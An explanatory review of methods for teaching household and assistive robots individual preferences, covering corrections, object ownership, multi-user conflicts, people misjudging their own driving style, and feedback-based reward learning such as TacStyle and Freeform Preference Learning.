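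Corrections help a robot keep up when a person's preferences change. Suppose someone asks for a drink 100 times and at some random point switches permanently from Coke to Sprite. If the robot is never told when it is wrong, its best strategy is to serve Coke for the first 50 requests and Sprite for the rest, and it will make about 25 mistakes on average. If it is corrected, it will make only one. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that without corrections, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of requests, while with corrections, it depends on how often the user's preferences change.

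Questions are still useful when the robot knows nothing yet. In the ideal case, each question with m possible answers divides the chance of a mistake by m, so two questions with three answers each would reduce it to a ninth or less. The proofs assume that users answer truthfully and that a correction reveals the right choice, but real people forget, and they sometimes say "not there" without saying where. The drop to 35.7% is a severe case, because few households would reverse all their preferences at once.

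A robot can also discard old data. When preferences shifted in the simulated kitchen, Silver and colleagues got the best results by clearing the robot's memory at each shift, as if the user had announced the change. Clearing it on a fixed schedule also worked, but the robot then had to relearn things that were still true. *CarryOn* (2026) tests whether a robot updates its plan when a user revises a dietary preference in conversation and later asks only for a sandwich. All these remedies need the user to speak up. If a user quietly moves the mug back every evening, the robot gets no correction unless it notices.

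### Recognising one person's things

A robot can't follow a rule like "Ruth's mug goes by the kettle" unless it can tell which mug is Ruth's. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) tested this ability with a real robot arm. They put three similar objects, such as slippers, on a table and told the robot to select "my slipper".

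Without further information, the robot was right 30% of the time, about what guessing would give. Adding a written description of the object raised this to between 40% and 45%. The researchers' own method, which uses about five photographs of the object, reached 80%. It uses a detection program to find every slipper in view, matches each photograph to the slipper it most resembles, and picks the slipper with the most matches. It then tints that slipper, say red, in the robot's camera image and changes the instruction to "select the red slipper". The robot needs no retraining because it can already identify red objects.

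Photographs helped more with some objects than with others. In simulation, they raised the success rate for a leather bag from 52.4% with the best text description to 89.2%, but for a cup only from 51.6% to 60.8%. Some of the failures occurred because the method processed each camera's image separately and could tint different objects in different views.

Words may still be enough to identify a mug, because these results come from giving the descriptions to a robot policy, which may be poor at using details such as a chip on the rim. A strong VLM might match the same description to the right object and leave the tinting to a program, but Lee and colleagues didn't test that combination. With a VLM as the teacher, it is probably most practical to put a few photographs in the prompt next to the written rule, since VLMs accept both.

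The robot also has to find out whose mug it is. *COOL* (2026) describes a robot that infers ownership by watching who uses which objects over a long period, and looks for more evidence when its memory is old or incomplete. This spares people a lot of questions, but handling an object doesn't prove ownership, since the person who does the washing-up handles everyone's mugs. *EgoAsk* (2026) is more cautious. Its prompt forbids the language model from inferring an owner from the way someone handles an object, and has it propose questions for the user instead. EgoAsk keeps only questions that general knowledge couldn't answer and whose answers would change what the robot does. It also treats ownership and permission to share as separate facts, because Ruth may own the mug and be happy for visitors to use it.

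### When the household disagrees

When several people share a kitchen, a robot can easily attribute one resident's wishes to another. *AFA* (2026) tested a shared home assistant for this confusion. Identifying the speaker and using only the memory stored for that person raised correct attribution from 35.7% to 61.3%, but many errors remained.

Knowing exactly who wants what wouldn't help a robot if two residents want the mugs on different shelves. *COMMET* (2025) gives GPT-4o five earlier cases and has it predict how the user would want the robot to act when, for example, another person is in its way or gives it a conflicting command. The robot can then act as its user would want, but the other person may reasonably object.

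Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that most research on personal robots assumes a single user. Their method treats each person's wishes and reasons as arguments that support or attack one another. Each argument starts with a base score τ between 0 and 1. Let E be the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers. Its final strength is

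τ + (1 − τ) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive

τ − τ × E² / (1 + E²) if E is zero or negative

Suppose the wish "keep the mugs on the low shelf" has a base score of 0.5. Ruth's reason, that she can't reach the high shelf, supports it with a strength of 0.9. Her daughter's reason, that a visiting toddler could pull the mugs down, attacks it with a strength of 0.6. E is then 0.3, and the low shelf scores 0.54. The same reasons count the other way for the high shelf, which scores 0.46, so the robot uses the low shelf. If the toddler goes home and the robot drops the daughter's reason, the low shelf's score rises to 0.72.

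The robot can show the family exactly which reasons led to its decision, which is harder with a learned reward model. But much of the family's dispute may then be about the base scores. If the daughter's worry had a strength of 1 instead of 0.6, the robot would choose the high shelf, and the formula doesn't determine whose worry deserves more weight. Civit and colleagues demonstrated the method on a case in which a caregiver and the person receiving care want different things during a frailty assessment. They examined how the base scores changed the outcome, but a case study can't show whether real families would accept the result.

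Even when a household agrees on what it wants, a model may not act on it. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten VLMs on 8,707 synthetic images of household scenes in which different actions serve different values. By default, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the prompt told them to prioritise a value that conflicted with their defaults, they chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average, compared with roughly 85% for random choices among the seven or so actions per scene. Part of the difficulty was working out which action served the value. A concrete rule, such as "don't enter the bathroom when the door is closed", would avoid that step, but the study tested broad values rather than house rules.

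## What works when people cannot put the preference into words?

Preferences about how a robot moves are harder to write down than house rules. People can be wrong about what they like, a word like "firmly" covers a wide range of pressures, and people discover some preferences only when they see the robot do something they dislike. Even a vision-language model that followed its prompt perfectly would teach the robot the wrong preferences, because the prompt would be false, vague or incomplete.

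### People who misjudge their own taste

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people want a self-driving car to drive as they do, as engineers have often assumed. Fifteen students each drove a 9.6-mile track in a driving simulator. In a later session, they rode through parts of it as passengers in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. They didn't know that one of the styles was theirs, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings to disguise it.

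The researchers calculated how defensive each style was from measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. The styles people rated highest were significantly more defensive than their own driving. But on each of the four driving tasks, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and 46% to 67% were wrong about which style was actually closest. In defensiveness, the style people preferred correlated at 0.86 with the style they believed was theirs, which correlated at only 0.40 with their actual style.

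A passenger who says "drive the way I do" may be sincere and still not want it. If a teacher model took the request literally and compared the car's driving with recordings of the passenger's, it would often reward a style too aggressive for them.

Participants' beliefs about their own driving matched what they wanted (0.86), but they gave both ratings after riding in each style. Some may have enjoyed a ride and then concluded that it resembled their own driving. In that case, a self-description written beforehand would be less useful than the 0.86 suggests.

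The preference for caution also wasn't universal. Six of the 15 people never preferred a different style to their own, and the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one task, changing lanes around a slow car, several people had driven more cautiously than the defensive car. One of them complained that their own style left more room "than I would have probably". The study offered only four styles, so it could not identify the style each person would ideally want.

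Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) had similar results in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, which used a more realistic simulator that moved with the car. Thirty-two people completed the study on simulated rural roads. They rated comfort on a scale up to 10, giving a passive style 8.4, a car that stayed in the centre of its lane 7.9, a replay of their own driving 7.1, and a sporty style 5.8. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay. It may have scored lower partly because it repeated any mistakes people made while getting used to the simulator.

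People seem to have responded to something about the driving styles that few of them could have put in a prompt. The styles reacted differently to oncoming traffic, with the passive one reacting most, but only 15% of participants clearly noticed a difference. Yet when another vehicle approached, participants reported feeling about as relaxed as before in the passive style and significantly less relaxed in the other three. The reaction to traffic may not fully explain this, because the styles also differed in other ways, such as how hard they accelerated.

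A generic teacher could learn from other people that most passengers want a car to drive more calmly than they do, much as Hertel and colleagues found with the smoothness of robot arms. But it couldn't learn from other people how much more calmly a particular person wants the car to drive.

### Turning "a bit firmer" into a number

TacStyle, which Robledo and colleagues built, uses the wording of a request to choose a point on a scale learned from demonstrations of one task done in different styles, such as wiping a table with different pressures. One network, the encoder, compresses each demonstration into a single number z, the style code. A second network, the policy, learns to reproduce the demonstrated actions from z and the robot's sensor readings. The same readings call for different actions in a gentle wipe and a firm one, so the policy can predict them accurately only if z contains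 information about the style.

This doesn't guarantee that the codes are evenly spaced. A code halfway between the gentlest and the firmest wipe might produce one that is almost fully firm. TacStyle therefore adds a second loss, which makes the distance between two codes proportional to the difference in behaviour:

L_prop = average over pairs (i, j) of (|zᵢ − zⱼ| − β × d(i, j))²

Here d(i, j) is the average distance between the robot's states at matching times in demonstrations i and j, and β is a learned scale factor. Training minimises the error in the predicted actions plus λ × L_prop, where λ sets how much the spacing counts.

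Suppose that wipes A, B and C get steadily firmer, so that d is 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C. If β is 0.5, codes of 0, 0.5 and 1 give a loss of zero. If B's code were 0.9, its distance from A would be 0.4 too large and its distance from C 0.4 too small, and the average loss would be about 0.11. Training would then push B's code back towards the middle.

When a user makes a request, a language model, GPT-4o mini, chooses the code, z. Its prompt contains the range of z, the current value, and a description of each end, such as "gentle" and "firm". The prompt also defines "slightly more" as moving 10–20% of the range towards the relevant end, and "much more" as 30–40%. If z runs from 0 (gentle) to 1 (firm) and is currently 0.5, "a bit firmer" should give a value between 0.6 and 0.7.

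The user only has to recognise the right pressure, not name it, because they can repeat "a bit firmer" until the robot gets there. But the researchers' rule sets what "a bit" means, and it is the same for everyone. Someone who wants a 3% change would have to overshoot and come back, or find a phrase that the language model interprets as a smaller step.

Robledo and colleagues tested TacStyle on a simulated arm wiping a table and a real arm folding a T-shirt with a person. They compared it with language-conditioned policies, which take the wording of the request directly as input. TacStyle came closest to the requested styles in both tasks, including styles missing from the demonstrations, although it had labels for only the two extremes. The language-conditioned policies did about as well when they had labels for every demonstrated style (five for wiping and three for folding), but they did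 worst when they too had labels for only the two extremes. The proportionality loss made a substantial difference in folding but little in wiping, where only a few of the arm's joints control the style.

The difference was clearest with relative requests. Starting from the tightest fold, the researchers asked five times for a fold "a bit more loosely than before". TacStyle loosened the fold progressively, while the language-conditioned policy soon settled on one tightness, even when the prompt also described the previous fold. The policy's language encoder gave "more tightly" and "more loosely" similar codes, so opposite requests led to similar behaviour.

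No real users took part in these tests. A second copy of GPT-4o mini, given extra information about the task, wrote both the labels and the requests. The meaning of "moderately firm" probably differs less between the two copies than it would between a person and a language model. The researchers also measured errors in the gripper's position, not the pressure on the table.

TacStyle handles only one dimension of style, so it cannot represent "wipe firmly but slowly". The distance d also includes every difference between two demonstrations, whether or not the user cares about it. That matters little when someone has deliberately varied only the wiping height, but in recordings from a real kitchen, the code might depend mostly on where the sponge started.

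### Reacting to what the robot did

Users who watch the robot first can notice preferences they would not have thought to mention. PrefCLM used this by revising its scoring programs after each round of comments.

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, tested how much effort such reactions take. Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen, then gave feedback in three ways:

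- In a questionnaire, they chose a level for each setting, such as slow, medium or fast. This took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average.
- In their own words, they reacted to each phase of the task. This took 6 minutes 16 seconds, and they used between 4 and 226 words.
- In pairwise comparisons, they chose between combinations of settings. They completed about 41 of the 153 comparisons before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes.

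At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. Participants found free reactions less demanding than comparisons on every measure of workload. They also found free reactions less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, although the reactions took two minutes longer. The test was somewhat unfair to comparisons, since a method that chose its pairs well would not need to ask about all of them.

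Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, sorted each person's reactions using a framework from occupational therapy, then turned them into rules for the robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it gave notifications. The framework helps separate reasons for the same request, such as wanting a slower robot because of a physical limitation or because a fast one feels unsafe. Occupational therapists confirmed that the rules were safe and reflected users' preferences. Therapists can check that a rule follows from what someone said, but not whether the person has judged their own taste correctly. The rules set speed only to low, medium or high, so the method works better for identifying new wishes than for specifying amounts.

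*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on users' reactions. The user watches one attempt by the robot and says how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove".

The system has to learn what such comments mean before it meets the user. Its training data consist of pairs of trajectories, A and B, each with a sentence describing how B differs from A. One network converts each trajectory into a list of numbers φ, and a language model called T5 converts the sentence into a list ψ of the same length. Training minimises

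−log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The dot product multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results, so it is large when ψ points in the same direction as the change from A to B. The sentences describe differences without approving of them, so "move faster" can describe a change that a particular user would hate.

When a user comments on a trajectory, the system adds ψ, which represents the comment, to φ, which represents the trajectory. The sum represents an imaginary trajectory with the requested change. Using the Bradley-Terry model, the system trains a reward model to score φ + ψ above both φ and φ + ψ′, where ψ′ represents a comment the user could have made but didn't. If someone mentions the stove and not the speed, the system infers that distance from the stove matters more to them than speed.

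Assuming that unmentioned qualities don't matter can let one comment teach a reward model more than a single comparison can, but the assumption is risky. People also leave out qualities they haven't consciously noticed, such as the cars' reactions to oncoming traffic, and the model would then treat an important quality as unimportant.

In the main user study, ten people taught a real robot arm to take a spoon from a hook above a pan. They gave 20 comments in one condition and made 20 comparisons in the other. On average, they rated the version that learned from comments 23.9% higher in the survey, and each comment took 11.3% less time than a comparison, including typing. People spent less time watching because they saw only one attempt per comment. Over the course of training, they also gave higher ratings to the attempts that the reward model scored highest.

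Nine of the ten people were satisfied with the time efficiency of comments, but only one was satisfied with the time efficiency of comparisons. More people found comparisons convenient, though (eight, versus six for comments). A good interface might therefore offer both, particularly for someone who knows which attempt they prefer but can't explain why.

In a third study, with another ten people, the system chose which attempts to show. It picked the ones it estimated would reveal most about the user, much as *Coloring Between the Lines* chose its questions. Survey ratings were 8.31% higher than when it chose at random, but the improvement in ratings of the robot's behaviour was not statistically significant. The system had only 32 attempts to choose from and showed 20 of them, so a random choice would have included many of the same ones.

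The real-robot system had learned language about three things: speed, distance from the pan, and how well the robot picked up the spoon. The last is mostly task success, so some of the improvement may have come from better grasping rather than a better match to each person's style. The system would struggle with an unfamiliar object or a vague comment like "be careful around that stove". Because training pushes ψ towards a fixed length, the system may treat "a bit faster" and "much faster" as nearly the same amount of change.

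### Comparing one quality at a time

Users can struggle to compare two attempts when each is better in a different way. Suppose a robot is serving toast. In attempt A, it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, but puts it neatly on the plate. In attempt B, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. If people split evenly over which is better overall, a reward model gives both attempts the same reward and learns nothing about hygiene or neatness.

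*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* describes a method, FPL, in which people name the qualities that matter and compare the attempts on each one. The reward r(A | k) is then the score of attempt A on quality k, and the loss for a pair is

loss = −[log P₁ + log P₂ + …]

where Pₖ is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the person's choice on quality k, using the two attempts' scores on that quality.

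In the toast example, suppose the model gives video A a score of 0 for hygiene and 2 for neatness, and gives video B 2 for hygiene and 0 for neatness. It then assigns a probability of 0.88 to each of the person's choices, and the total loss is only 0.25. The model learns about hygiene and neatness separately from one pair of videos, whereas a single overall label would have mixed them together.

Each label also took people a little over half as long, because they watched a pair once and then answered several questions. When they could name their own qualities for the toast task, they used 41 labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics. Some were synonyms, such as "speed" and "fast". The reward model can learn from both because it builds on a VLM that already captures some of what such words mean.

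Some criteria emerged only as the robot improved. In repeated rounds of folding shorts, people first commented on whether the robot made each fold at all. Once it could fold reliably, they paid more attention to wrinkles and alignment. A description written before the first round might well have left out these later criteria.

The researchers tested FPL on four real tasks and two simulated ones. For the real tasks, they compared it with policies trained on one overall preference per pair, and with policies that imitated demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts:

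| Task | FPL | One overall preference | Imitating demonstrations and successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

FPL's average success rate was 38 percentage points higher than the next best method's. Part of this gap comes from the cube task, where the other methods had little chance of doing well because they gave the person no way to specify which of the three bowls they wanted. Without that task, the gap is 33 points.

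These are mostly measures of task success, so they show that detailed preferences help a robot learn a task, but not that each user got the style they wanted. Style also improved somewhat. In the table-setting task, policies trained only on success often got the plates to the right places by dropping them, while FPL's separate labels included how carefully the robot moved.

### Changing the style without retraining

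FPL is most promising for individual preferences because of how it trains the policy. It scores every recorded attempt on every quality and converts each score to

(r − μ) / s

where μ is the average for that quality and s is the standard deviation. A value of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above average. The policy learns to reproduce each attempt from a prompt that contains the attempt's scores. Later, someone can change the scores in the prompt to request a different style, such as 2 for smoothness and −0.5 for speed, and the robot needs no further training.

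In the cube task, the prompt contained a high score for the requested bowl and low scores for the others. The choice of bowl is a goal, but a simulated task combined a goal with a style. The prompt specified which of two pegs the robot should put a nut on and how fast. The original demonstrations contained fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow placements on the right one. When the prompt asked for a fast placement on the right, which no demonstration had shown, FPL succeeded every time and took about 35% less time than the better of the two versions trained on overall preferences. It also worked on the left peg when the researchers changed the scores.

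Most people can agree which of two attempts was faster or smoother, even if they want different speeds. Developers could therefore train one reward model per task on many people's labels, and each household would only have to choose its target scores. The user-blind limit would then apply mainly to qualities whose meaning people dispute, such as how formal a table setting looks.

This works only if people are asked which attempt was faster, rather than which speed they preferred. If one person prefers the slower speed and another the faster, their pooled labels will cancel out, just as labels of overall preference do.

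Users would still need help choosing the scores, since few people know whether they want 0.8 or 1.4 standard deviations of carefulness. A language model could adjust the score after a comment like "a bit more carefully", as TacStyle does with its style code, but neither study tested this combination. Some combinations of scores also might not work. For example, the policy may not be able to act both very fast and very carefully if no recorded attempt did both.

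### Choosing without any words

FPL still requires someone to name the quality. The method in *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets people teach a robot without naming it, by ranking three motions from worst to best. Three motions have six possible orders, so a ranking can carry up to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of information, while a choice between two motions can carry at most one.

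It is hard to choose which three motions to show. A system that selects only the most informative comparisons shows motions with similar predicted appeal to the user. Even after it has learned what the user wants, it keeps showing mediocre options, so the robot doesn't seem to improve. A system that searches for better motions near its current best guess does improve, but the options may look too similar to rank.

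Dennler and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their method represents each motion as a short list of numbers and samples many candidates around its current best estimate. It divides the candidates into three groups and shows the user the motion at the centre of each. The user ranks these three motions, and the method moves its estimate towards the ones they liked. This way, the options improve over time but remain different enough to tell apart.

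Fourteen people used the combined method and two alternatives to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make expressive gestures. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated how well the robot adapted at 5.18 with the combined method, 4.69 with the plain search and 4.48 with the informative questions. They also found the combined method significantly easier to use than the plain search and ranked it first overall.

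Ranking suits people who react to a quality they can't name, but it only works if the options differ in that quality. The researchers prepared 1,000 handovers and scaled each to last nine seconds, so nobody could choose a quicker one. The participants were university students who dragged boxes around a screen, which many people who need an assistive arm could not easily do.

### What is left for the pretrained model

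| Method | What the user does | What a pretrained model does | Who gave feedback in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TacStyle, Robledo and colleagues | Asks for a style or an adjustment | Converts the request into a number | A language model |
| Shankar and colleagues | Reacts freely to videos | Turns the reactions into rules | 10 adults with paralysis |
| Hirota and colleagues | Comments on one attempt at a time | Converts comments into directions of change | 10 people in each of three studies |
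| *Freeform Preference Learning* | Names qualities and compares attempts on each | Scores videos on each quality, after further training | Annotators, probably including some of the researchers |
| Dennler and colleagues | Ranks three motions | Nothing | 14 students |

The FPL paper credits three of its authors with collecting preferences and doesn't describe any outside participants. Its labels are good evidence that the method can learn from detailed judgments, but people who helped design the training may be unusually good at spotting and naming the robot's mistakes.

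Only FPL uses a VLM to score videos, but the VLM learns its scores from people's comparisons. In the other methods, a pretrained model either interprets the user's words or isn't involved. None of these methods relies on a model to guess how firm, fast or close a particular person wants the robot to be.

A VLM could still reduce the work for users. FPL used 295 pairs of attempts for the toast task alone, which is too many to ask of every household. A VLM could label the qualities that it can see and that people largely agree on, such as whether the robot used the spatula, while programs measure speed from the robot's records. Users would then need to give only a few comments or rankings about the qualities on which people differ.

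It isn't clear how much those comments or rankings would add to a good written description. The user studies by Hirota and colleagues and by Dennler and colleagues compared different ways of giving feedback, but didn't compare them with giving the robot only a description written beforehand. A direct test would have each person write a description of their wishes for one robot, teach a second robot by reacting to what it does, and then try both without knowing which is which.
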